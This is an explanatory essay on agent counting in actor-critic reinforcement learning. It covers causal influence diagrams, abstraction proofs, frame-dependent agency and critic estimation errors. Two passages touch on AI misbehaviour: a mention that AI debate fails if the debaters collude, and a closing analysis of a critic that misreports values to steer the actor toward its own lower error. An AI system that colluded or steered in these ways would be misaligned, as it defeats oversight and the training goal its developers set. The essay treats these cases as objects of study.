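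3. The two sides of the inequality in the simple rule are the expected rewards of actions 0 and 1. The rule always picks the larger one, which is what best response to reward requires.

The earlier example shows what this agreement covers. The original chances of reaching state 1 were 0.2 and 0.9, and the original chances of a reward were 0.1 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1.

| Change to the system | Critic's report | Action in the detailed model | Action in the simple model | Chance of state 1 | Expected reward |
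|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.24, 0.73) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Swap the state chances | (0.73, 0.24) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Swap the reward chances | (0.66, 0.17) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Swap the state chances and hold the action at 1 | (0.73, 0.24) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

With the critic free to respond, swapping the state chances moves the action from 1 to 0, just as it would for a single reward maximiser. Swapping the reward chances moves the action as well, and now the pair avoids state 1, where rewards have become rare. The pair was therefore never after state 1 for its own sake. A little algebra makes this general. The gap between the two expected rewards is

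$$Q(1) - Q(0) = (s_1 - s_0)(r_1 - r_0)$$

so the pair always takes the action that makes the better-paid state more likely.

This result supports using the path test on the coarse diagram. If the test shows an incentive to control the state there, the action rule will adapt when the action's effect on the state changes, and by Proposition 17 the real pair will adapt in the same way. The critic's calculation becomes part of the single agent's decision rule. Jørgensen and colleagues call this marginalising out one of the agents. In other applications, their framework combines the decisions of many agents into one.

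### What the equations leave out

The proof covers a one-step problem. In a longer task, a critic predicts the return under the current policy, so the correct predictions change whenever the actor's rule changes. The two decision rules would then depend on each other, whereas in the one-step equations only the actor's rule depends on the critic's. The substitution in step 2 relies on that one-way dependence.

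In the equations, the critic is also accurate about every action, including the one the actor doesn't take, and both networks have already settled. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that such models don't naturally describe learning, and that agents who learn at the same time can cycle through strategies without settling. The reward maximiser in the coarse diagram therefore describes the system at the end of successful training.

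The simple model has no variable for the critic, so a change to the critic can't be translated into it. The model can represent the last row of the table, where the actor is held fixed, because it contains the action. But in the earlier case, the critic stays fixed during the swap and the actor keeps taking action 1. An analyst who used the simple model for that case would translate only the swap and wrongly predict action 0 and a reward of 0.73. The proposition is still true because its intervention mappings don't cover changes to the critic.

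### When no agent can emerge

The same framework gives a result in the other direction. A mechanism is independent if it keeps the same setting in every context, like the physical law that links altitude to temperature. Proposition 16 shows that if a variable in the simple model has detailed counterparts that all have independent mechanisms, the variable's own mechanism can't be a non-trivial agent. This holds for a strong mechanised abstraction, provided that the value mappings keep different values of the variable's causes distinct.

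The proof starts with any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each context results from some change to the detailed model. The independent mechanisms behave identically under both changes, so by the consistency condition, behavior in the simple model is also the same in both contexts. Combining parts that never adapt therefore can't produce an adaptive agent.

The proviso about distinct values prevents a change in a system's environment from being mistaken for a change in its rule. For example, a thermostat might have a fixed rule that heats a room when it is cold and not when it is warm. In a harsher winter, it heats more often. In a simple model that treats cold and warm as one value, the thermostat would then seem to behave differently in the same situation, as if its rule had changed.

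If the actor is frozen, the actor-critic's action rule becomes independent, so by the proposition the actor-critic can't be a non-trivial agent in the coarse diagram. Freezing only the critic also stops the action from responding to the environment, but the proposition doesn't apply, because the actor's rule would still respond if somebody replaced the critic. The proposition gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for the absence of an agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example of such a theorem.

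They suggest that results like this could help to check AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate stops being safe if the debaters collude, which would amount to forming a collective agent with its own goal. But debaters that are still in training adapt, so Proposition 16 in its present form can't rule out collusion between them.

### A shared utility is not enough

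The actor and the critic form one agent although their utilities differ, but two agents with the same utility may not form one, as the small shared-utility game described earlier shows. Under best response, the game's detailed model has two solutions, one where both agents choose 0 for a utility of 1 and one where both choose 1 for a utility of 2. A model in which a single agent makes both choices has only the second solution. The two sides of the consistency condition therefore don't match, so the one-agent model is not a mechanised abstraction. Giving the single agent a different utility wouldn't fix the mismatch, because a single decision rule that depends only on the payoffs gives one answer for each set of payoffs.

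The conclusion changes if the agents use first-mover rationality. Such an agent needs a belief model, which specifies which other mechanisms are agents and what their utilities are. It anticipates how those agents will adapt by assuming they will best-respond to whatever rule it adopts. In the shared game, each agent expects the other to match its choice, which gives a utility of 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. Both therefore choose 1, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the one-agent model is a strong mechanised abstraction in this case.

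This conclusion depends on how the agents break ties. Suppose each agent chooses 0 or 1, and they receive a reward of 1 if their choices differ and no reward if they match. Each expects the other to adapt, so it regards both choices as equally good, and both might choose 1 and receive nothing. A single agent in control of both choices would never make them match. First movers avoid this outcome only if they take each other's choice into account when breaking ties.

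Counting agents by their utilities gives different answers from the abstraction test. The colouring rule would give the two players of the shared game one colour, as it does for the human and the robot in the assistance game, but it gives the actor and the critic two. Under best response, the abstraction test counts the players as two agents and the actor and critic as one, because it depends on whether the parts coordinate well enough for one goal to predict what they jointly do. In the actor-critic equations, the critic tracks the environment and the actor follows the critic, so they can't fail to coordinate. In the shared game, the players can get stuck at the worse solution.

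Assuming that the critic is accurate rules out the earlier bad outcome, in which the actor never tests the critic's false prediction for action 1. Without this assumption, that outcome would be a second solution. The single reward maximiser has no corresponding solution, so the consistency condition would fail.

### Countries as collective agents

An exact match between models is a demanding standard, and Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a one-agent model fits. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its own pollution level $q$, and each citizen has the utility

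$$U = a\,q - b\,q^2 - d\,Q^2$$

where $Q$ is the total pollution of all five countries and the coefficients $a$, $b$ and $d$ differ from citizen to citizen. The experimenters then lower the value that citizens place on pollution, $a$, as a tax or a campaign might. In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, and a neural network learns how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' preferences.

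Jørgensen and colleagues compare three ways of voting. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country then picks the level with the highest total utility. In median voting, the country adopts the median vote. In the random dictator system, the country follows the preferences of one randomly drawn citizen. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the countries, on 500 changes that were not in the network's training data. The baseline always predicts the outcome from before the change. For the random dictator, that outcome is averaged over draws.

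| Voting system | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is a check on the method. Adding up utilities of this form gives another utility of the same form, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that an exact abstraction exists, and the remaining error comes from imperfect estimation. They had no such guarantee for median voting, so its low error is more interesting. The country behaves much as if it had preferences of its own even though its citizens disagree.

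The random dictator result shows one way collective agency can fail. In any single draw, each country behaves exactly like an agent because it acts on its dictator's utility, but no fixed utility predicts its behavior from one draw to the next. A model that makes one prediction for a random outcome will have large errors however well it fits, and the baseline has them too.

The successes are also less telling than the percentages suggest, because of the freedom in the intervention mapping. In the simple model, a country's best pollution level is

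$$q_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{2} - \delta_c\, Q$$

where $\alpha_c$ measures how much country $c$ values its own pollution and $\delta_c$ how strongly it reacts to the total. The network may choose every $\alpha_c$ afresh for each change in the citizens' preferences, so it can reproduce any set of pollution levels by setting $\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$. Any voting rule with a predictable result could then pass, provided the network can learn the pattern. A stricter test would let $\alpha_c$ depend only on the citizens of country $c$, so that events abroad could affect the country only through total pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept, and for the actor-critic the algebraic proof is much stronger evidence.

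### Group agents in philosophy

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that organisations such as companies, trade unions, governments and churches can be agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises the conditions they regard as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. An agent must have representational states such as beliefs, motivational states such as desires, and a capacity to process these states and act on them. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a group can meet these conditions even if its members don't share beliefs or desires.

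By these conditions, the actor and critic together are a better candidate than either alone. The critic's output represents how much reward each action will bring, but only the actor acts on the environment, and its only information about the environment is that output. Neither network alone prefers more reward to less, since the critic's training corrects errors about low and high rewards alike, and the actor would follow false estimates as readily as true ones. The pair has all three elements, if a list of two numbers counts as a belief.

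Philosophers disagree about whether a group's inner workings matter to whether it is an agent. Functionalists require internal states that play the right causal roles, while interpretivists require only that beliefs and desires make sense of the group's behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues call List and Pettit's account functionalist, but *Two theories of group agency* classes it as interpretivist. The paper argues against interpretivism on the grounds that, unlike functionalism, it can't accommodate distinct groups that always have exactly the same members, such as two committees made up of the same people.

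Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion is on the interpretivist side, since they treat the group as a black box and judge the model by its predictions. They can reply to a functionalist that we treat people the same way, because it is far easier to predict what someone will do from their beliefs and preferences than from their neurons. Some theorists think that individual minds also consist of smaller agents. If they are right, having parts with separate jobs can't disqualify the actor-critic from being one agent.

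*Explaining collective agency* rejects the black-box approach even for organisations and defends a version of interpretivism that looks at the intentional states of individual members. For an actor-critic, the paper's objection is strongest when somebody changes the critic. We can usually ignore a person's neurons when predicting what they will do, but not after a brain injury. Likewise, we can predict how the pair will respond to a new environment by treating it as one agent, but we need a detailed model of its parts to predict the effect of damaging or freezing the critic.

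## The case that the number depends on the model

Kenton and colleagues accept both the detailed diagram of the actor-critic, which has two agents, and the coarser diagram, which has one. On the third view, they can accept both because the number of agents is a property of the model rather than of the system.

### How leaving out a variable changes the answer

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to illustrate the problem. A designer draws a blueprint $B$, a factory builds a thermometer $T$ from it, and the variable $C$ represents whether the readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, $B$ is a decision and $C$ is its utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if temperature were measured on another scale.

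If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, a change of scale alters the thermometer itself, so $T$ becomes the decision. This doesn't contradict the full model, because the mechanism of $T$ now describes which thermometers get built rather than how the thermometer depends on the blueprint. If the modeller leaves out $C$ instead, $T$ becomes the utility, as if the designer wanted a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake. In general, if a model omits a decision but keeps the variables it affects, the procedure labels those variables as decisions, and if a model omits a utility but keeps its causes, the procedure labels the causes as utilities.

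The thermometer has one agent in every version, but similar omissions change the number in the actor-critic. Kenton and colleagues don't work through these cases, but we can resolve them with their two checks for terminal edges. Suppose we leave $W$ out of the model while the critic still learns to reduce its error. In the full model, the arrow from $\tilde{Y}$ to $\tilde{Q}$ was not terminal, because the critic stopped responding once $W$ no longer depended on $Y$. Without $W$, $Y$ has no effects left to cut, so the arrow becomes terminal. The actor's rule also has a terminal edge from $\tilde{Y}$, so the actor and critic now get the same colour.

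| Variables in the model | Decisions | Utilities | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A, S, R, Q, Y, W$ | $A, Q$ | $Y, W$ | 2 |
| All except $S$ | $A, Q$ | $Y, W$ | 2 |
| All except $W$ | $A, Q$ | $Y, R$ | 1 |
| All except $Q$ | $A, Y$ | $Y, W$ | No valid diagram |
| $A, S, R$ only | $A$ | $R$ | 1 |

Leaving out $Q$ gives $Y$ two labels. $Y$ is a decision because its mechanism now includes the critic's predictions, and a utility because the actor still adapts to it. A causal game doesn't allow a variable to be both.

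### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of dependence affects every part of the concept of agency. They start from an account in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

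The boundary can even run through a neural network. Abel and colleagues use an example from Jiang in which the agent could include all of a network's layers, or only the last few, with the rest treated as its environment. To show that the source of action depends on a frame, they cite Kenton and colleagues' remark that discovering an agent is relative to a choice of variables. Goals need a principle that separates meaningful ones from trivial ones, since even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be described as having 20° as its goal. Adaptation depends on which changes count. A fixed policy looks adaptive if it only has to take different actions in different states, but not if it has to change its response to the same input.

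The choice of boundary affects the count most directly in the actor-critic case. If we draw the boundary around the actor alone, the critic is part of the actor's surroundings, but if we draw it around both, the critic is part of a larger system that acts on the state to get reward.

The weakest part of Abel and colleagues' argument is their claim that these choices are arbitrary. They say they have no formal proof and no settled rule for choosing a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power could serve as a rule. If some frames predict better than others, the choice between them isn't arbitrary.

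In a related argument, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) hold in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measuring a system's goals shows how well a formal model fits the system, rather than an objective property of it. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in the maze is the same in each case.

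The actor's goal is ambiguous in the same way. While the critic is accurate, an actor that seeks reward takes the same action as one that seeks predicted reward. The earlier swap of state probabilities distinguishes these goals if the critic stays fixed. But the experiment can only distinguish goals that someone has thought to express in the model's variables.

Reading the goals directly from a network's weights would avoid that choice. Rajcic and Søgaard tried a simple version of this. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in weights, but they concede that the classifiers' limitations might explain the failure. The networks were also very small, so the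 result is weak evidence about large ones. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

### Relative but not arbitrary

A natural reply is that a count can depend on a model and still be right or wrong. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' theorem implies that, for any system that meets their assumptions, two experimenters who use the same variables and interventions will draw the same diagram.

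The comparison with speed also requires a rule for converting one answer into the other. Jørgensen and colleagues' abstraction provides one for the actor-critic by deriving the three-variable model from the six-variable model. The model without $W$ has no such derivation. An agent's utility in these diagrams is the sum of its utility variables, so the single agent in that model would try to maximise $Y + R$. It would predict the highest possible reward, 1, for every action, because this raises $Y$ without lowering $R$. A real critic's predictions are (0.24, 0.73). So although two of the models in the table give a count of one agent, only the one with $A$, $S$ and $R$ describes that agent's goal correctly.

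Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that matter to the analysis, either as means of influence or as ends. It should be clear how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. Each variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. This advice narrows the choice of model further, but the six-variable and three-variable models can both meet these conditions, so it doesn't settle the number of agents. The choice between the two models depends on whether the analyst needs to predict the effects of changing the critic.

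It is less clear whether the presence of any agent depends on the model. In a comment on his and his colleagues' online post, Zachary Kenton said he expected a coarser choice of variables to preserve the presence of agency but not the number of agents, though he had no results on this. In the paper, he and his colleagues are more cautious and write that coarse-graining may affect whether agents are discovered. Extreme coarse-graining must do so, because a model with a single variable has no arrows between mechanisms and therefore no agents.

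### Which variables are rules?

This reply assumes the modeller has already separated ordinary variables from mechanisms. Ryan Carey, another researcher on causal influence diagrams, objected in the same comments that physical systems don't come divided this way. To apply the definition, we would need to know what counts as a policy, and whether the things that shape it count as representations of its influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle must be for us to say it fights to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

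Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that repetition provides a natural division between events and mechanisms. In the paper's bandit example, the choice and the reward are events in a single round, while the policy and the reward mechanism carry over to the next. The modeller leaves the first round's events out of the graph, then merges the two copies of each mechanism. Observing the merged policy means observing the later copy, and intervening on it means setting both. Everitt also said the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers.

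An actor-critic also trains over many rounds, so Everitt's method applies to it. But the method starts from a list of ordinary variables, and the two counts differ over whether that list includes the critic's report, $Q$. The critic's predictions are stored numbers that, like a policy, persist between rounds and change through learning. A modeller can treat each use of these numbers as an event in the round, which makes $Q$ an ordinary variable and leads to two agents. If the modeller instead treats the stored numbers as part of the rule for choosing actions, only $A$, $S$ and $R$ occur in each round, and there is one agent.

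Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes another way that dividing the variables differently can change the number of agents. In a system with two learners, a modeller could treat one learner's rule as an ordinary variable that need not settle. The system may then have stable outcomes in which only the other learner settles, and the unsettled learner is better modelled as part of the environment. Ånestrand concludes that finding every possible description in terms of agents would require considering every way of dividing the variables.

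So Carey's objection limits the reply. The number of agents is determinate only relative to a set of variables, a division into events and rules, and a set of interventions, and no experiment within the procedure can settle which to use. The problem is worse for reflexes and ants than for software, because engineers know which numbers a training procedure updates and when, so they have far fewer reasonable divisions to choose from.

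### The actor-critic in another formalism

Ånestrand also models an actor-critic, using a textbook version in which the critic rates states instead of actions. Both networks learn from the same quantity, the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma\, \hat{v}(S') - \hat{v}(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state before the action, $S'$ is the state after it, $\hat{v}$ is the critic's estimate of a state's value, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A positive error means the action turned out better than the critic predicted. The updates then make the action more likely and raise the critic's estimate for $S$.

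From these updates, Ånestrand infers that the actor maximises $\delta$ while the critic tries to bring it to zero. The diagram gives the two decisions different colours and marks $\delta$ as a utility in both. Ånestrand therefore counts two agents, as Kenton and colleagues do, but also notes that we can describe the whole as a single goal-adaptive system if we keep only action, state and reward.

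Kenton and colleagues' colouring rule would merge the two agents in this diagram, so the agreement depends on reading the goals off the algorithm instead. Both decision rules respond to the mechanism of $\delta$, and $\delta$ has no effects to cut, so terminal edges join both rules to that mechanism. To get two colours, the modeller has to add a separate variable for the critic's loss, such as $-\delta^2$. $W$ has this role in Kenton and colleagues' diagram.

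Ånestrand points out that modellers sometimes have to construct such utility variables from others, and that it makes no sense to intervene on the mechanism of a constructed variable. Kenton and colleagues' test depends on this kind of intervention. For an actor-critic, an engineer can make the intervention by rewriting the critic's loss function, but this changes the critic's training objective and not the world it learns about.

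The two versions also differ in how the actor learns. With $Q$-values, the actor gets information about the environment only through the critic's estimates. In Ånestrand's version, the error includes the observed reward. In the earlier one-step task, expected rewards are 0.24 for action 0 and 0.73 for action 1. The episode ends after one action, so the next state contributes nothing to the error. If the critic has learned a value of 0.73 for the starting state, the expected error is $0.73 - 0.73 = 0$ for action 1 and $0.24 - 0.73 = -0.49$ for action 0.

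If we swap the state probabilities and keep the critic fixed, the two errors swap too, and an actor that keeps trying both actions will switch to action 0 by itself. The state now also lies on the path from the actor's decision to its utility, so the path test, applied to the actor alone, finds the incentive to influence the state that it missed in Kenton and colleagues' diagram. It missed the incentive there because the critic rates actions, which not every actor-critic's critic does.

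### Frozen policies

Suppose training has ended and both networks are frozen. If we then swap the state probabilities, the actor still takes action 1 and the critic still makes the same predictions. No mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure finds no decisions or utilities, and the diagram is an ordinary causal graph with no agents. The same two networks can therefore count as two agents, one or none, but they count as none only when the changes are made after training.

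Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for a thermostat. If its heater began to cool the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, but designers who knew about the heater would have built it differently. Under their definition, the thermostat is therefore an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

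Kenton and colleagues say only that a learned policy is *generally* not an agent, and a language model could be an exception. They count humans as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and telling them in words is enough. Suppose we tell a language model with frozen weights that a command which used to save a file now deletes it, and the model stops using the command. Its behaviour has adapted to a change in what its actions do, even though its weights haven't changed.

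Whether this makes the model an agent depends again on what we count as an event and what we count as part of the decision rule. If we treat the announcement as an event that the model observes, the model's rule is a fixed function from prompts to responses, and the announcement leads to a different output just as a cold room does for a thermostat. But if we treat the announcement as a lasting condition under which the model makes many choices, the rule for those choices has changed.

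The same ambiguity applies to people. Ånestrand suggests that if we model a person's memory as an ordinary variable, their policy may change very slowly, because they use their memory in roughly the same way each time. On that reading, somebody who sees an out-of-order sign on a lift and takes the stairs has not adapted their policy either. Kenton and colleagues want humans to count as agents, so to be consistent they should prefer the second reading and also count a language model that adapted in this way. In his comments, Everitt mentions a half-developed idea of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves instead of inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training. He thought humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

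One changed response would be weak evidence, since the model might avoid any command that appears in a warning. The checks for terminal edges suggest a better test. We could tell the model that nobody needs the file any more, or that the command no longer affects it. If the model had been avoiding the command to protect the file, it should no longer have that reason to avoid it. Any agent found this way would be the language model alone, because the critic has no role in writing responses after training. The count for such a model is therefore zero or one.

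### When policy and critic share a network

The experiments on the actor-critic hold one network fixed while the other learns. But engineers can build the policy and the critic as a single network, with shared layers that feed two outputs. Kenton and colleagues' definition requires every ordinary variable to have exactly one mechanism of its own, and their algorithm returns an error if it doesn't find this. They also assume that an experimenter can give any variable any rule. With shared layers, a change to the critic's weights may also change the policy, and some combinations of policy and critic may be impossible under any setting of the weights.

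When an actor and its critic share parameters, training only the critic can also change the actor. In a toy network, a single shared number $h$ determines both outputs. The critic predicts a reward of $h$ for action 1, and the actor takes action 1 with probability $\sigma(4h)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. At $h = 0.73$, the actor chooses action 1 about 95% of the time. If we then swap the state probabilities and train only the critic, $h$ falls to 0.24 and the probability of action 1 drops to 72%.

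An experimenter who mistook this drop for adaptation would draw an arrow that doesn't reflect anything the actor was trained to do. Freezing $h$ would prevent the mistake, but then the critic couldn't learn either. In a larger network, each output could also have layers of its own, so freezing the shared layers would still allow some learning. But if the actor then failed to respond, we couldn't tell whether it had no reason to adapt or its own layers couldn't express a better rule.

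One way round this is to let an old copy of the actor choose the actions while the network trains as a critic. That gives a clear answer, but the answer applies to two separate networks. Another way is to let the two outputs share a mechanism. Ånestrand describes diagrams in which one mechanism serves several variables, but those variables are independent draws from the same distribution, whereas a policy and a critic produce different kinds of output. A third is to follow Jiang and draw the boundary inside the network, so that the shared layers belong to the environment of both outputs. Each output would then learn in an environment that the other's training keeps changing.

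The one-agent model can be tested even on a shared network, where the experiment that would establish two agents isn't possible. The test doesn't require separate changes to the policy and the critic. An experimenter only has to change the environment, let the whole network retrain, and check whether the action is now the one that earns the most reward.

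## Where the two descriptions predict different behaviour

When the critic is accurate, the one-agent and two-agent descriptions both predict the action with the highest expected reward, as Proposition 17 guarantees for the one-step task. Their predictions can differ when the critic is wrong. The one-step task used so far has expected rewards of 0.24 for action 0 and 0.73 for action 1. The calculations on it below are illustrations rather than published results. Experiments on larger systems help show which of these situations arise in real training.

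Small errors do little harm. Write $\mu(a)$ for the true expected reward of action $a$, and suppose that each of the critic's predictions $Q(a)$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$. If the actor picks $a$ over $b$, then $Q(a) \ge Q(b)$, and so

$$\mu(a) \ \ge\ Q(a) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ Q(b) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ \mu(b) - 2\varepsilon$$

The pair never loses more than $2\varepsilon$ of expected reward. In the running example the two actions are 0.49 apart, so errors below 0.245 can't change the action. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest relaxing the best-response requirement to allow for cases like this, so that an agent may adopt any rule whose utility is close to the highest available. By that standard, a pair with a slightly inaccurate critic could still qualify as one agent that pursues reward.

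### When the critic overrates an action

If somebody tampers with the critic so that it outputs a value of 0.9 for action 0 and 0.73 for action 1, the actor takes action 0, and expected reward falls from 0.73 to 0.24. The two-agent model predicts this directly because it includes the critic's output as a variable.

The one-agent model has no change that corresponds to the tampering. An analyst could represent the result by holding the action at 0, but would first have to use the detailed model to work out that the actor would choose 0. Matching the actor and critic together to the one-agent model's single decision doesn't help either, because Jørgensen and colleagues' framework translates a change to such a group only if the change sets every mechanism in it, and the tampering sets just one.

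If the critic keeps learning, the error soon disappears. Because the critic overrates action 0, the actor keeps taking it, which is the only way to get the rewards that correct the mistake. Those rewards average 0.24, so they pull the prediction down. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, and we use the average reward in place of individual ones, three updates lower the prediction from 0.9 to 0.72. That is below 0.73, so the actor returns to action 1.

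This correction is less reliable in longer tasks, because there the critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its learning target for one step is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $Q(s', a')$ is the value that the critic itself predicts for the next state and action. If the critic overrates the next step, it will come to overrate this one too. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, show that such errors add up over all the steps that follow. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, an overestimate of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1.

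The higher of a critic's estimates also tends to be too high, even when its individual errors average zero. For example, two actions might each be worth 0.5, with the critic's estimate of each equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate is then 0.6 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the fourth, so it averages 0.55.

Researchers already knew this effect from methods that always take the highest-rated action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a version of it for an actor that updates its policy in small steps. They compare this actor with a hypothetical one that updates using the true values. The real actor's new policy gets at least as high a rating from the critic as the hypothetical actor's, but its true value is no higher. So if the critic doesn't underrate the hypothetical actor's policy on average, it can't underrate the real actor's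 on average, and will usually overrate it.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm, on simulated hopping and walking robots. The critic's average prediction over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy.

DDPG computes the critic's learning targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic. In a further experiment on the hopping robot, Fujimoto and colleagues varied how fast this copy changed. When they kept the actor fixed, the critic's estimates settled at every speed. When the actor was learning from the current critic, fast-changing copies made the estimates diverge. The critic learned in the same way in both conditions, so the failure came from the two networks adapting to each other, which a model with a single reward maximiser can't represent.

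Their remedy, an algorithm called TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller of their predictions in the learning target. It also updates the actor half as often as the critics and adds a little noise to the actions in the target. They tested it on seven simulated tasks, with ten random seeds and a million steps per run. TD3 earned the highest return on five tasks, tied for the highest on one, and finished slightly behind an existing version of DDPG on the other. They also ran four of the tasks without the twin-critic minimum, leaving everything else in place.

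| Simulated robot | Return with the minimum | Return without it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 3% higher |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 44% lower |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 43% lower |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 80% lower |

The environment and the reward were the same in both columns, so a model that contains only action, state and reward would predict the same return in each. That prediction would be badly wrong on three of the four robots. These 2018 results come from simulated robots, and they don't show how large such errors are when engineers train language models.

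There is some reason to expect the critic to matter less there. PPO's update compares the observed outcome with the critic's rating of the text so far. Take the one-step task again, let the actor choose action 1 with probability $p = \sigma(u)$, and let $b$ be the critic's prediction before the action. The average push on $u$ is then

$$p(1-p)(0.73 - b) - p(1-p)(0.24 - b) = 0.49\,p(1-p)$$

The critic's prediction $b$ cancels out of the average update, so a critic that wrongly predicts 0.9 can make individual updates noisier but doesn't change how strongly they push the actor towards action 1 on average. This cancellation depends on using observed rewards. Over a long response, an update may replace some of those rewards with the critic's later predictions, and then the critic's errors can bias the actor's updates.

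### When the critic underrates an action

An underrated action gets no such correction, because the actor doesn't take it. The actor and critic that Kenton and colleagues describe can therefore get stuck, as they did earlier when the critic wrongly predicted 0 for action 1. They also get stuck if the critic reports (0.24, 0.1). The actor never takes the action rated 0.1, so that estimate isn't corrected and the expected reward stays at 0.24, even though each network is at a best response to the other.

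The one-agent model wrongly predicts action 1 here, while the two-agent model allows both this outcome and the better one. To predict which outcome the pair will reach, we also need to know the critic's initial predictions and which actions the actor has tried.

A pair stuck in this way may not look like an agent from outside. If we swap the state probabilities, action 0 becomes the better one. The critic moves to (0.73, 0.1), and the actor doesn't change. If we swap them back, the critic returns to (0.24, 0.1), and the actor still takes action 0. An experimenter who made only this change, and recorded only action, state and reward, would see a choice that never responds to its consequences, much like the rock in the pipe, even though the critic adapted each time.

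The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that currently look worse. Suppose the actor takes action 1 in 5% of rounds. With updates of the same size as before, three trials raise the prediction for action 1 from 0.1 to 0.27, enough to make the actor switch. Three trials take about 60 rounds on average. If the actor keeps exploring at the same rate after switching, it loses about 0.02 of expected reward per round.

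Fujimoto and colleagues' actors took purely random actions for the first 10,000 steps on two of the tasks and for the first 1,000 on the others. After that, the experimenters added a small random amount to each action. With such noise, an actor mostly tries actions close to its current one, so it could leave a very different, underrated action untried. Bista still lists ignoring exploration among practical pitfalls in 2026.

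The twin-critic minimum, which takes the smaller of two critics' predictions, makes underrating more likely. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it biases the estimates downwards, and cites several experiments that found this. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this bias to overestimation. They argue that the actor avoids actions the critic underrates, so those errors don't spread through its updates. In the one-step task, however, the errors persist because the actor avoids those actions. An engineer who adopts the minimum therefore relies more on exploration to find good actions that the critic underrates.

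*Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) combines the minimum with a limit on how far the policy may move in each update, measured by KL divergence. The paper derives an upper bound on the critic's error that shrinks when consecutive policies stay close. The penalty in RLHF instead measures the distance from a fixed reference policy.

### When the critic anticipates the actor

A critic might also underrate action 1 because doing so lowers its own error. In the earlier example, a critic with first-mover rationality preferred to keep the actor on action 0, where rewards are slightly more predictable. The critic's lowest expected squared error is 0.1824 on action 0 and 0.1971 on action 1, a difference of only 0.0147.

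The critic's report of (0.24, 0.1) would keep the actor there. Someone who only watched the pair couldn't tell whether the critic was steering the actor or had no data on action 1.

Making the actor explore would help distinguish the two kinds of critic. A critic that merely lacks data corrects its predictions once the data arrive, however rare the trials are. A steering critic has to account for the loss from a false prediction in the rounds where the actor tries action 1. If those rounds make up a share $x$ of the total, its best option is to predict about $0.24(1-x) + 0.73x$ for both actions, with the prediction for action 0 slightly higher.

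| Share of rounds on the lower-rated action | Expected squared error, accurate report | Expected squared error, best steering report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1971 | 0.1824 |
| 5% | 0.1964 | 0.1945 |
| 10% | 0.1956 | 0.2055 |

Steering benefits the critic only while the exploration share is below about 5.7%. Above that, even a critic that anticipates the actor does best by reporting accurately.

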